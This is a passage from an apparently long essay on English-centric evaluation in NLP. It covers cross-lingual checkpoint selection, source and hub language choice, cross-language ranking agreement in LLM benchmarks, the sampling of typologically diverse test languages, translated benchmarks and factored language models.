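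Directional agreement measures how often English results are misleading, but not how much accuracy is lost as a result. In Turkish the loss seems small, since the ten checkpoints chosen using English data scored between 60.3% and 61.9%. In Thai they scored between 51.0% and 55.3%, while the best result from choosing on Thai data was 57.3%.

Keung and colleagues recommend that researchers also report an "oracle" score, which they get by training on English but choosing the checkpoint on target-language data. This gives an upper limit on what transfer could achieve. A team with no labelled Thai data couldn't choose a checkpoint this way, but the score would make published results easier to compare.

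Directional agreement can be converted into a rough value of *r*. In the selection model, two randomly chosen candidates have the same order in both languages with probability

*p* = ½ + arcsin(*r*) / π

An *r* of 0.8 gives about 80% agreement. Converting agreement back to *r*, 88% for French on XNLI implies about 0.93, 59% for Spanish on MLDoc implies 0.28, and 35% for Turkish implies −0.45, in which case choosing at random would be better than using English scores. The true values are probably somewhat closer to zero, because Keung and colleagues left out pairs with nearly equal scores in the target language.

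These values apply to snapshots of a single model that is learning from English data. Training on Turkish data wouldn't cause this kind of forgetting, so *r* could be much higher when a team compares two designs trained on Turkish. But the experiment also makes published comparisons of transfer methods less trustworthy. On test sets of this size, a difference of 2.5 points would normally count as statistically significant. Changing only the seed produced larger differences in all seven MLDoc languages and in seven of the 14 XNLI languages, so a new method could look better by luck.

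### English as the default source and hub

Sometimes researchers use English without comparing it with other languages. XTREME and XGLUE, two popular benchmarks for cross-lingual transfer, supplied training data only in English, even for tasks whose original datasets included other languages.

Turc, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer*, tested whether English is the best language to train on. They measured how well a source language *S* transfers to a target language *T* as

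*Z*(*S* → *T*) = (score in *T* after fine-tuning on *S*) / (score in *T* after fine-tuning on *T*)

Dividing by the score in the second set of brackets adjusts for how a task may be harder in some languages. On XNLI, for example, Multilingual BERT fine-tuned on English was 89.0% as accurate on Turkish as when it was fine-tuned on Turkish. Fine-tuning on German instead raised this to 91.3%.

The researchers averaged *Z* over all the target languages and compared each source with English. They used Multilingual BERT and mT5, a later Google model that generates its answers as text. Besides XNLI, they tested on PAWS-X, which involves deciding whether two similarly worded sentences mean the same thing. The table gives the advantage over English in percentage points. PAWS-X does not include Russian or Turkish.

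| Source language | XNLI, Multilingual BERT | XNLI, mT5 | PAWS-X, Multilingual BERT | PAWS-X, mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | +2.0 | +2.2 | +1.3 | +1.0 |
| Spanish | +1.8 | +1.4 | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| Russian | +1.6 | +2.5 | – | – |
| Chinese | −0.1 | +2.8 | +0.5 | +1.8 |
| Turkish | −0.7 | +1.2 | – | – |

German beat English in all four columns, although its training data was a machine translation of the English data. To check whether machine translation was helping, Turc and colleagues also trained models on a smaller set of XNLI sentences that people had translated. German still beat English, by 1.2 points with human translations and 0.6 with machine ones. Turc and colleagues caution that a language with good translation software may look like a better source than it is. But translation quality can't fully explain why some languages were poor sources, since Swahili did 8.9 points worse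 than English even with human translations.

The third task was answering questions about a passage. With Multilingual BERT, training on Russian beat training on English by 2.8 points, averaged over languages other than English, German and Russian. With mT5, training on English beat training on German by 3.0 points and Russian by 4.2. Turc and colleagues then pretrained another mT5 on much less text, with an equal share from each language, and both German and Russian did slightly better than English. English's advantage with the original mT5 may therefore come from how that model was pretrained.

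Another source language beat English in five of the six combinations of model and task. On XNLI and PAWS-X, the best source language beat English by an average of 1.3 to 3.0 points. Using English by default was a modest mistake, and researchers could have found it sooner by trying German.

Researchers who aligned word vectors also defaulted to English. When vectors are trained separately for each language, the vector for Turkish *ev* has no relation to the one for English *house*. An alignment program can fix this by finding a rotation *M* that minimizes the difference between *X*₁ and *MX*₂, where *X*₁ holds the vectors of words in one language and *X*₂ holds the vectors of their translations. With more than two languages, researchers usually keep one language fixed, called the hub, and rotate the others to match it, and they nearly always made English the hub.

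In *Should All Cross-Lingual Embeddings Speak English?*, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2019) tried each of ten languages as the hub. They measured how often the nearest vector in another language was a correct translation, for all 90 combinations of source and target language. English was the best hub for only 17 of them. In a second experiment, with seven more distantly related languages, it was best for 7 of 42. Using the best hub for each pair instead of English raised average accuracy from 36.0% to 37.3% in the first experiment and from 28.1% to 29.1% in the second.

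These figures are not as bad for English as they look. If all ten hubs were equally good, each would be best for about nine of the 90 pairs, so 17 is a good result. The figure of 37.3% also depends on choosing each pair's hub after seeing the test results, which overstates the gain a team could expect in practice. Anastasopoulos and Neubig say that English isn't a bad hub, since it did better than a hub chosen at random. But in the first experiment Spanish and Galician beat a random hub by about twice as much as English did, and in the second Russian beat it by four times as much.

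The paper also describes a problem with tests that always involve English. The Greek word for "peaceful" changes with gender and number, and Italian distinguishes *pacifico* (singular) from *pacifici* (plural), but English has only *peaceful*. If a program confuses the singular and plural forms, a Greek–English test can't reveal the mistake, but a Greek–Italian test can. Nearly all the standard test dictionaries had English on one side, so Anastasopoulos and Neubig built 4,704 more for other pairs.

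The ranking of methods also reversed between their two experiments. A method that aligned all the languages together beat the bilingual programs on most pairs in the first, but a bilingual program called VecMap won on the large majority of pairs in the second. The joint method starts from words with identical spelling, which are scarce when two languages use different alphabets, as Korean and Hindi do. VecMap instead starts from patterns of similarity within each language. An English–Korean test would probably have favoured VecMap as well, so the results support testing on distant languages, whether or not English is one of them.

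### Whether models rank the same way in every language

Recent studies of large language models find much more agreement between languages than Keung and colleagues did between checkpoints. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from local school, university and licensing exams. It ranks models in each language and compares each ranking with one based on the average over all languages, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

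The median correlation was 0.952 and the mean 0.859. The correlation for Turkish was 0.983. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best average and was the best model in 55 languages. Another model beat it in the other 36, but the difference was statistically significant in only eight. In Turkish, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was ahead by less than half a point, 94.8% to 94.3%.

The mean is lower than the median because a few languages had very different rankings. The lowest correlation was 0.007, for Oromo, a language of Ethiopia. This isn't good evidence that different models suit Oromo, because the best one answered only 27.0% of the four-option questions correctly, and guessing would give 25%. The difference looks more substantial in Maithili, spoken in India, where Google's smaller Gemma 3-12B scored 47.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 37.1%, though on only 245 questions.

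English isn't one of the 91 languages, so the overall ranking doesn't show whether English scores are a good guide to scores in other languages. But Romanou and colleagues also tested the models on English translations of all the questions. Across the 23 models, the average scores they report for the English versions and the originals have a correlation of 0.98. Someone who chose a model by its English score would nearly always have chosen a good one for the other languages.

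As in the Morpho Challenge, the correlation is so high partly because the candidates are so unequal. They range from small models that anyone can download to the leading commercial systems of early 2026. Models of similar size are a harder test:

| Model (7 to 8 billion parameters) | Questions in English | Questions in the original languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-8B | 59.3 | 54.5 |
| Aya Expanse-8B | 49.3 | 39.4 |
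| Mistral-7B | 47.8 | 35.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 47.0 | 34.7 |
| Apertus-8B | 42.6 | 38.0 |

Qwen scores highest in both columns, so choosing by the English score still picks the best model. But Apertus, from a Swiss project to build models for many languages, is last in English and third in the original languages. Someone choosing between Apertus and Llama by the English score would pick the wrong model.

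A small extension of the selection model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a model's score in any language is the sum of its general ability, with standard deviation *g* across models, and a separate part for each language, with standard deviation *s*. If the parts are independent, the correlation between two languages is

*r* = *g*² / (*g*² + *s*²)

With *g* = 10 points and *s* = 3, *r* is 0.92. Variants of one model might differ much less in general ability, and with *g* = 2 and the same *s*, *r* falls to 0.31. If the scores are also normally distributed, the model with the best English score out of ten will score below the best Turkish scorer in Turkish by about 1.3 points on average in the first case and 3.8 in the second. The loss is larger among similar candidates because general ability no longer determines which one scores highest. These numbers are invented, but they show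 how rankings of very different models can agree closely across languages even when English scores are unreliable for choosing between checkpoints. A team developing a method spends much of its time comparing similar versions, where *r* is likely to be lower.

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, found that translated English tests can rank models differently from tests written in the target language. They tested 29 models, from under 2 billion parameters to 70 billion or more, in five Nordic and Baltic languages. They compared scores on translations of MMLU, a widely used English exam benchmark, with scores on tests written in each language. Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two tests rank the models, was 0.89 for a set of Swedish entrance and licensing exams and 0.51 for questions about Swedish people and events. Ignoring ties, this means that 94.5%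 of model pairs were in the same order on both tests in the first case and 75.5% in the second.

Thellmann and colleagues point out that high agreement may reflect only general strength, because strong models do well on most tests. They therefore checked whether the translated scores helped predict the local ones after accounting for model size and reading ability in the language. The scores clearly helped in four of seven comparisons and helped less reliably in two. They did not detectably help for the questions about Sweden, the only ones without answer options. When they also accounted for each model's score on the English MMLU, the translated scores still helped in six of the seven, so even a translated English test contained information about performance in the other language that the English original lacked.

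*Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found that English was a weaker guide to performance in Basque. It ranked models by which Basque answers people preferred. Average scores on Basque benchmarks had a rank correlation above 0.80 with these preferences. For English benchmarks, the average correlation was positive but not statistically significant, and for Spanish benchmarks there was no correlation. Some individual English and Spanish benchmarks had strong negative correlations, because models that improved in Basque tended to get worse in the other two languages. In terms of the selection model, the Basque and English parts of the score were no longer independent, which can push *r* below zero.

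Agreement also depends on the subject being tested. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) compared benchmark rankings with people's preferences in Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian. For MGSM, a set of math problems, the rank correlation was between 0.71 and 0.85 in all five languages. For other translated tests, it varied considerably between languages.

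### English as a scientific control

Researchers can defend a shared English set-up as a scientific control. To find out whether a new technique helps, they compare systems with and without it and keep everything else the same. If everyone uses the same English datasets, a team can also compare its results with those of earlier papers without rerunning the older systems.

Ruder and colleagues discuss this defence in *Square One Bias in NLP* and call it "only seemingly a good idea". They object that a technique's effect may depend on the circumstances, including the language, so an improvement in English may not be an improvement elsewhere. Ideally, researchers would test each technique under as many circumstances as possible. When that isn't feasible, Ruder and colleagues think the field would learn more if researchers chose the circumstances at random.

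A proper control requires both systems to use the same language, but that language doesn't have to be English. A team can compare two parsers just as fairly on Turkish. The particular advantage of English is its stock of earlier results and datasets, which saves work.

The case for choosing a test language at random depends on how many teams do it. Suppose that the benefit of a technique varies between languages with a standard deviation of 2 points, that each experiment has a measurement error of 1 point, and that English is no more typical than any other language. One experiment in English estimates the average benefit across languages with a typical error of √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2 points. An experiment in a randomly chosen language has the same error, so a single team gains nothing by switching. But if a hundred teams all use English, the typical error of their combined estimate is 2.0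 points, because they have measured the benefit in English precisely but learned nothing about how it varies between languages. If each team chooses a language at random, the error falls to about 0.2 points.

This assumes that the other languages have tests as good as the English ones. Small or badly translated datasets would increase the measurement error. Random choice would also make two papers harder to compare directly. A practical compromise is to keep an English test for comparison with earlier work and add tests in other languages. Researchers would then have to decide which languages to add and how to combine the scores.

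### How to choose languages and combine their scores

Testing in many languages can repeat the problem if most of them are similar, as the name-finding results in 41 languages showed in an extreme case. Pikuliak and Šimko also illustrate the problem with a smaller test, on three similar Iberian languages and one Indo-Iranian language. With invented scores, it might look like this:

| | Method A | Method B |
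|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 80 | 76 |
| Portuguese | 80 | 76 |
| Galician | 78 | 74 |
| Persian | 50 | 60 |
| Average of the four languages | 72.0 | 71.5 |
| Average of the two groups | 64.7 | 67.7 |
| Lowest score | 50 | 60 |

Method A has the better average because the three Iberian languages are counted separately. If they count as one group and Persian as another, B wins. Balanced sampling, which includes the same small number of languages from each group, has a similar effect. But the result depends on how the groups are defined. All four languages are Indo-European, so grouping them by family would make A win again. Pikuliak and Šimko acknowledge that such decisions are matters of opinion.

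Another option is to compare methods by their worst language. In an average, large gains for some speakers can offset losses for others, while a worst-language score gives priority to the speakers a method serves least well. But the result can then depend on one unreliable test. In the exam questions that Romanou and colleagues collected, the worst language for many models might be Oromo, where even the best model scored close to chance, so a worst-language ranking could be decided by luck.

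Many researchers describe their choice of languages as "typologically diverse", but they don't agree on what this means. *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?* (Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues, 2024) found 110 papers that made the claim. Many didn't justify it, and four didn't name their languages at all. The others used a median of 11 languages. English was the most common, in 63 papers, followed by German, Russian and Finnish.

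The researchers compared these samples by averaging the grammatical distance between every pair of languages in each paper. On this scale, Danish is 0.22 from Norwegian, 0.59 from Spanish and 0.69 from Japanese. The papers averaged 0.64. The least diverse sample consisted of English, French and Spanish. The researchers also counted how many of each grammatical feature's possible values appeared in a sample, because a method may fail on a feature that none of the test languages has. They found that a skewed sample can make a method look better across languages than it is.

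Many teams try to ensure diversity by choosing languages from different families. In a follow-up, *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (2024), Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues show that this is unreliable. They used Grambank, a database of grammatical features for 2,467 languages and dialects, and found that a language's closest grammatical match belonged to a different family 32% of the time.

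One proposed method measures the distance between two languages directly. It counts the yes-or-no features on which they differ, scales the count up to allow for missing information, and takes the square root. If the database covers 150 of 209 features for both languages and they differ on 30, the distance is √(30 × 209/150), or about 6.5. A program then picks a set of languages that are far apart.

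Test languages can be sampled in two ways, depending on the purpose. Variety sampling selects languages that cover the widest range of features, including rare ones, which makes it useful for finding languages where a method fails. Probability sampling selects languages that are as independent of one another as possible, so that no group dominates, which makes it a better basis for an average. Both are limited to languages that have suitable test data. In the 110 papers that claimed diversity, several European languages appeared more than 50 times each, while no language of the Americas appeared more than ten times.

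## How large language models perform outside English

A large language model such as GPT or Claude uses the same parameters for Turkish, Hindi and English. If it works about equally well in all three, its users may have little reason to care that researchers chose its methods largely by testing them on English.

### The newest scores by language

At least one company's best models now come close to this. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a guide for software developers, gives results on Global-MMLU, a version of the MMLU exam benchmark in 42 languages. It lists English and 14 others, and each figure is a percentage of the same model's English score. These are eight of the 14:

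| Claude model | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 98.3 | 98.4 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 97.4 | 96.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

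All four models scored highest in English. But Fable 5.2, the strongest, scored only 1.5% lower in Yoruba, a Nigerian language with far less text online than English. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 13% lower in Yoruba.

These losses look small partly because the scores are close to 100%. If Fable 5.2 answers 95% of the questions correctly in English, it would answer 93.6% correctly in Yoruba, and its error rate would rise from 5.0% to 6.4%, an increase of more than a quarter. If Haiku 5.5 answers 90% correctly in English, its error rate would more than double in Yoruba, from 10% to about 22%.

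The gaps used to be much larger. An earlier version of Anthropic's guide reported that Claude Opus 4.1, a leading model of 2025, achieved 80.3% of its English score in Yoruba and 89.8% in Swahili. That version used a different translation of MMLU, which may explain some of the change. OpenAI's report on GPT-4o lists results for an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 80.3% on one test in English, 27.3% in Yoruba and 6.1% in Amharic.

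Averages are less informative than scores for each language. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports an average of 94.0% over the 42 languages of Global-MMLU. A model could reach that average by scoring 95% in 41 languages and 53% in the other.

Independent tests show larger differences. On the local exam questions Romanou and colleagues collected, the leading models did very well in Turkish but barely better than chance in Oromo, which has tens of millions of speakers. Faulty questions may explain part of the Oromo result. Still, good scores in 14 languages that a company chose to list are weak evidence of how well its models handle thousands of others. These tests also measure only whether answers are correct. Researchers know less about how safely models behave outside English because they have studied safety mostly in English.

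### A comprehension test in 12 languages

Large language models don't always perform best in English. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) gave three models a short reading test in 12 languages. Each of the 40 items describes a situation and asks a yes-or-no question. One begins "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and asks whether Mary deceived Lucy.

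Linguists adapted the English items into 11 languages that they spoke natively, changing a verb where the grammar required it. Each model took the test 40 times and answered every question three times in each run. Forty native speakers of each language took it too. The table gives the estimated percentage of correct answers, with the languages in order of the models' average:

| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
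|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Italian | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| Russian | 97 | 81 | 91 | 90 |
| German | 94 | 87 | 82 | 88 |
| Catalan | 94 | 92 | 87 | 77 |
| Dutch | 95 | 77 | 89 | 85 |
| Turkish | 96 | 78 | 85 | 88 |
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Chinese | 97 | 89 | 86 | 73 |
| Arabic | 95 | 77 | 79 | 74 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

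English ranked sixth for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3. For Grok-3, it was one of the top five languages, whose scores did not differ significantly. All three models did better in languages whose vocabulary is close to that of Spanish. Closeness to English mattered less, and GPT-4o scored slightly lower in languages closer to English.

Moskvina and colleagues suggest that tokenizers may work more efficiently for some languages than for others. They attribute the low scores in Greek and Japanese to a combination of script and limited data. Limited data seems an unlikely explanation for Japanese, which is in Joshi and colleagues' best-supplied class of languages. Since there were only 40 items, a few translations that happened to confuse the models could also have lowered a language's score. Running the same questions 40 times measures a model's answers to them precisely, but doesn't show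 whether other sentences would rank the languages the same way. The three models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do much better.

These scores are a small test of whether a model's English result is a good basis for choosing it for other languages. Grok-3 scored highest of the three models in English and also had the highest average over the other 11 languages, at 82.5%, compared with 81.4% for GPT-4o and 79.4% for DeepSeek-V3. But in seven of those languages, another model beat it by two to six points. DeepSeek-V3 scored lowest in English but highest in Italian and Turkish.

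### Finding a number in a long text

Kim, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *One ruler to measure them all*, compared 26 languages on much longer texts. They took a book in each language, inserted sentences that assign a "magic number" to a word, and asked the model for the number, telling it to answer "none" if there wasn't one. With texts of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, six models averaged 88% in Polish and 83.9% in English, which came sixth. Chinese was fourth from the bottom with 62.1%, although plenty of Chinese training text exists.

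OpenAI's o3-mini-high did much to lower the English average. At 128,000 tokens, it scored 92% in Polish and 67% in English. Averaged over six models, that 25-point difference contributes about four points, roughly the whole gap between the two languages. On the simplest version of the task, o3-mini-high was especially likely to answer "none" when the number was present, so allowing that answer may have affected the ranking.

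The test used only one book per language, which may also have affected the results. In German, a small model gave the magic number as 1,600, a figure it had taken from the novel, where a character's home is at an altitude of 1,600 metres.

Kim and colleagues also had to decide what counts as the same length. One of their Tamil documents came to 42,124 tokens with Google's Gemini tokenizer and 103,990 with Alibaba's Qwen tokenizer. In the main experiment, they kept the number of tokens equal, so models had less text to search in languages that need more tokens per word. This doesn't explain why Polish beat English, because, as Moskvina and colleagues point out, English fell further behind when Kim and colleagues kept the amount of text equal instead.

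In these results, English does not always lead among languages with plenty of text, which contradicts the idea that models do best in English because they were trained on the most English. A shortage of text does seem to lower scores. At 8,000 tokens, models scored 11 points higher in the five languages with the largest Wikipedias than in the five with the smallest, and at 128,000 the gap was 34 points. The results don't show that methods chosen on English are the best ones for Polish, since other methods might have raised the Polish score further.

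### How much of the training text is English

Few developers publish the share of each language in their training data. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated these shares from text that models generated without a prompt. They gave each model only the marker that begins a text, had it generate 100,000 sequences of 1,000 tokens, and used a program to identify the language of each sequence. They assumed that a model trained mostly on English would write mostly in English.

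They checked the estimates on Llama 2, whose developer, Meta, had published each language's share. Kendall's tau between the published and estimated shares was 0.77 for one size of the model and 0.80 for another, so the estimates put about nine in ten pairs of languages in the right order. This supports the ranking of languages more than the exact percentages.

In one comparison of large language models, the estimated share of English in the training data was much higher than in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages where about 40% of documents are in English. This was true even of models designed to be multilingual. For Llama 2, the published share was about 90%.

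A team can try to correct the imbalance by training an existing model further on text in the team's own language. Takase and Honda examined several models adapted to Japanese this way, alongside models trained on a lot of Japanese from the start. On questions about Japanese culture, scores rose with the logarithm of the computing power used to train on Japanese text, so each tenfold increase raised scores by about the same amount. Adapted models followed roughly the same trend as the others, so starting from an English-heavy model didn't reduce the computing power needed to learn about Japan.

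Scores on math and exam questions translated into Japanese depended instead on the total computing power used across all languages. A Japanese team that adapts an existing model can therefore keep much of that model's math ability, but still needs to use computing power to teach it about Japan. Both trends explain only about 60% of the variation, because Takase and Honda compared models that different groups had built in different ways.

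### Why these gaps are weak evidence about methods

The amount and quality of training text, the fit of the tokenizer, the later stages of training and the quality of the test can all differ between English and Japanese at once. A model that does better in English than in Japanese therefore doesn't necessarily use methods that suit English.

Further training alone can change a gap enormously. Takase and Honda tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and two models that Japanese companies had developed from it. These are their scores on MGSM, the set of translated math problems:

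| Model | English | Japanese | English lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 87.2 | 76.0 | 11.2 |
| ABEJA's version | 90.8 | 32.8 | 58.0 |
| ELYZA's version | 61.6 | 69.2 | −7.6 |

All three come from the same original model, so its basic design can't explain why the English lead ranges from 58 points to less than zero.

The effects of tokenizers and training data are especially hard to separate. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) measures the share of a model's vocabulary that appears in 3,000 sentences of a language. For Arabic and one Qwen model, the share was 1.6% (2,469 of 151,669 tokens). Models tended to translate worse when this share was low, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.72. But developers usually build a tokenizer's vocabulary from a sample of text, so a language with few tokens of its own probably had little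 training text as well. The correlations can't show whether the poor translations come from the tokenizer or from the lack of training text.

The tests may be better in some languages than in others. Google's Gemma-3-27B scored 84.4 on MGSM in Swahili, 80.4 in French and 75.6 in Japanese, although French and Japanese have far more text online. Differences between the translations are one possible reason.

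It is just as hard to tell why the gaps have narrowed in newer models. If Fable 5.2 is nearly as accurate in Yoruba as in English, its developers may have found methods that suit Yoruba, or they may have used a larger model and more Yoruba text. Accuracy scores also don't measure how many tokens a model uses. Two models could be equally accurate in Tamil while one needs 2.5 times as many tokens for the same document, as Qwen did compared with Gemini. To learn about a method, researchers need to compare it with another on the same text, as Bostrom and Durrett did with two tokenizers for Japanese.

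### What translated benchmarks measure

Developers often test models in other languages by translating English benchmarks. One of these, MMLU, includes questions about American law and history. A question might ask which amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. The answer is still the Fourth Amendment in Turkish, so a model can answer correctly if it reads Turkish well enough to recognise a fact it learned in English. The test doesn't cover what the Turkish constitution says about searches, which a law student in Istanbul needs to know. *LAG-MMLU* (2025), which tests models in Latvian and Giriama, a language of Kenya, raises a similar objection to MMLU's reliance on American English.

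Translated tests can also favour a different model from the one that knows most about a country. Takase and Honda's results include Sarashina2.2-3B, a model trained on a large amount of Japanese, with about a tenth as many parameters as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct:

| Test in Japanese | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Sarashina2.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Math problems translated from English | 76.0 | 60.4 |
| Exam questions translated from English | 61.2 | 30.2 |
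| Japanese general questions (NIILC) | 26.8 | 52.0 |
| Japanese quiz questions (JAQKET) | 49.9 | 68.2 |
| Exam questions on Japanese culture (JMMLU) | 84.3 | 81.9 |

Qwen scored far higher than Sarashina on both translated tests but far lower on two of the three tests about Japan. Someone who chose between them by translated exam scores would pick Qwen, which is better at math but, on most of this evidence, worse at answering questions about Japan.

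The problem may be smaller for the strongest models. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 averaged 93.0% on MILU, a benchmark of culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English. The model scored a similar 94.0% on the translated questions of Global-MMLU. The two tests may differ in difficulty, but the model has no obvious trouble with questions about India.

### Translating everything into English

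If translation is good enough, a team could translate its text into English and use an English model. It wouldn't matter whether the model's design suited Turkish, for example, because the model would only process English. Isbister, Carlsson and Sahlgren (2021) argued for this approach in *Should we Stop Training More Monolingual Models, and Simply Use Machine Translation Instead?*

One study compared BERT models made for Swedish, Norwegian, Danish and Finnish with English BERT models working on translated text. The task was to tell favourable Trustpilot customer reviews from unfavourable ones, with 7,500 reviews for training and 2,500 for testing in each language. The models made for each language used the original reviews, while the English models used translations from Google's system.

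The larger English BERT beat the Swedish, Norwegian and Danish models in their own languages, but not the Finnish one. It had more than three times as many parameters as they did. An English BERT of the same size as those models also beat the Norwegian and Danish ones, but scored about one point below the Swedish one. The Norwegian and Danish models had the least training text, with 2 billion and 1.6 billion tokens compared with 3.3 billion for English.

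Isbister and colleagues concluded that building a model for each smaller language may be unnecessary, provided that high-quality translation into English is available and the language has less training text than English. They argued that English models were improving faster than models for smaller languages could, and that this progress would improve translation too. A company could also save money and energy by running one large model instead of many.

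The two conditions are hard to meet together, because a language with little text usually also has poor machine translation. Isbister and colleagues thought poor translation probably explained the Finnish result. Swedish, Norwegian and Danish were favourable cases because they are closely related to English and have plenty of translated text.

The task also suited translation, because a bad review usually still sounds bad in another language. Isbister and colleagues saw no theoretical reason why other tasks should differ, but some, such as checking Turkish spelling, can't be done on an English translation at all, and others depend on details that a translation may lose. For example, Turkish *geldi* and *gelmiş* can both become "came" in English, though the second can signal that the speaker only heard about it or worked it out.

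They also tested XLM-R, a large multilingual model, on both versions of the reviews. The table gives its accuracy beside that of the BERT model made for each language:

| Model and text | Swedish | Norwegian | Danish | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT for that language, original reviews | 96.8 | 95.0 | 94.7 | 95.7 |
| XLM-R, original reviews | 97.5 | 97.2 | 97.7 | 95.6 |
| XLM-R, reviews in English translation | 97.0 | 96.8 | 98.2 | 95.5 |

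Translation changed XLM-R's score by about half a point or less in either direction. In Finnish, XLM-R classified only three fewer reviews correctly than the Finnish BERT on the original text. These results support using one large model instead of several small ones, but give little reason to translate.

Evidence on newer models is also mixed. Wizwand's *Multilingual Language Understanding on MMLU ProX-Lite*, a page that tracks published results, lists October 2025 scores for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with and without first translating every question, presumably into English. Translation raised accuracy by 3.7 points in Arabic and 2.4 in Korean, but lowered it by 1.4 in Japanese and 0.1 in German. Accuracy also rose by 0.8 points on the English questions, which needed no translation, so differences of around a point may be due to chance. The test probably also favours translation, because the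 questions were originally in English and translating them back brings them close to the original wording.

A user can also leave the text untranslated and write only the instructions in English. When Kim and colleagues gave models a Korean book of 128,000 tokens, switching the instructions from Korean to English raised accuracy from 61% to 78%. With an English book of 64,000 tokens, switching them from English to Korean lowered accuracy from 91% to 71%. But Polish instructions also improved results on the Korean book, so the models may have handled Korean instructions poorly rather than benefited specifically from English. Takase and Honda cite earlier work in which models did better on math problems when told to reason in English.

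How good a translation has to be depends on how well the model already handles the language. Suppose that a model answers a fraction *e* of four-option questions correctly in English and a fraction *d* in Yoruba. If translation preserves the meaning of a fraction *t* of the questions, and the model guesses on the rest, its score on the translated test is *te* + 0.25(1 − *t*). This is better than working in Yoruba only if

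*t* > (*d* − 0.25) / (*e* − 0.25)

If the English scores are 95% and 90%, as assumed earlier, translation would have to preserve 98% of the questions to help Fable 5.2, but only 82% to help Haiku 5.5. Translation is therefore most likely to help with smaller, cheaper models and in languages they handle badly.

Those are often the languages that are hardest to translate. Qian and Scherrer tested 15 systems on 22 combinations of source and target language, and found that translations scored higher on average when one of the languages was English. The English and non-English combinations came from different collections of text, which may explain some of the difference. But most of the language models did noticeably worse when translating from Khmer into English. A Khmer speaker using an English model would need that translation, and improving it requires methods that work on Khmer.

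## Whether English test scores decided which methods became popular

Pikuliak and Šimko suggest that other methods would have become popular if the field had been less centred on English. The papers that introduced particular methods offer some evidence about this, because they show which languages the developers tested on, what the alternatives were, and sometimes why people adopted one method over the others. The clearest support would be a case where researchers adopted the method that scored best on English and passed over an alternative that worked better in other languages.

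### Factored language models

Bender's own example of a better alternative to whole-word n-gram models is the factored language model, from Bilmes and Kirchhoff's *Factored Language Models and Generalized Parallel Backoff* (2003). It represents each word as a bundle of features. Turkish *evimden* ("from my house") might become the word itself, the root *ev*, the number "singular", the possessor "my" and the case "from". The model can then predict the next word from any of these features. *Syntactic and Semantic Features For Code-Switching Factored Language Models* (2017) gives the basic estimate as a ratio of counts, where *f* stands for the chosen features of the preceding words and *w* for the next word:

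*P*(*w* | *f*) = count(*f*, *w*) / count(*f*)

Suppose a model has to estimate how likely *çıktım* ("I left") is after *ofisimden* ("from my office"), a pair that never occurs in its training text. A whole-word model falls back on the overall frequency of *çıktım*, say 1 in 5,000 words. A factored model can ignore the noun's root and keep its case. If the text has 400 nouns in the "from" case and *çıktım* follows 20 of them, the estimate is 5%. Both models then scale their estimates so that all the probabilities add up to one.

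Ruder and colleagues point out that researchers nevertheless used whole-word models more often, and link this to the limited morphology of English. But Bilmes and Kirchhoff tested their model on English as well as Arabic. These are the perplexities they report (lower is better):

| Model | English newspapers | Arabic phone calls |
|---|---|---|
| Whole words, looking back one word | 320 | 175 |
| Whole words, looking back two words | 258 | 173 |
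| Best factored model, looking back one word | 266 | 167 |
| Best factored model, looking back two words | not reported | 166 |

A factored model that looks back one word beats a whole-word model that looks back two in Arabic, but narrowly loses to it in English. A team with only the English results could therefore have chosen the whole-word model. Among models that look back one word, however, the factored version reduced perplexity by 17% in English and only 5% in Arabic. The best English model used hand-labelled parts of speech, but the reduction was still 14% without them, so the English results were hardly a reason to abandon factored models.

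The model was also hard to design. A developer has to choose which features to use and in what order to drop them when a combination is missing from the text. Duh and Kirchhoff's *Automatic Learning of Language Model Structure* (2004) gave each Turkish word seven features, so a model that uses the previous two words has 14 to choose from. There are about 87 billion orders in which to drop all 14. The best model from a lengthy manual search, guided by linguistic knowledge, had a perplexity of 584, worse than the 545 of a model that used whole words. A program that created new designs from the more successful ones lowered the perplexity to 453.

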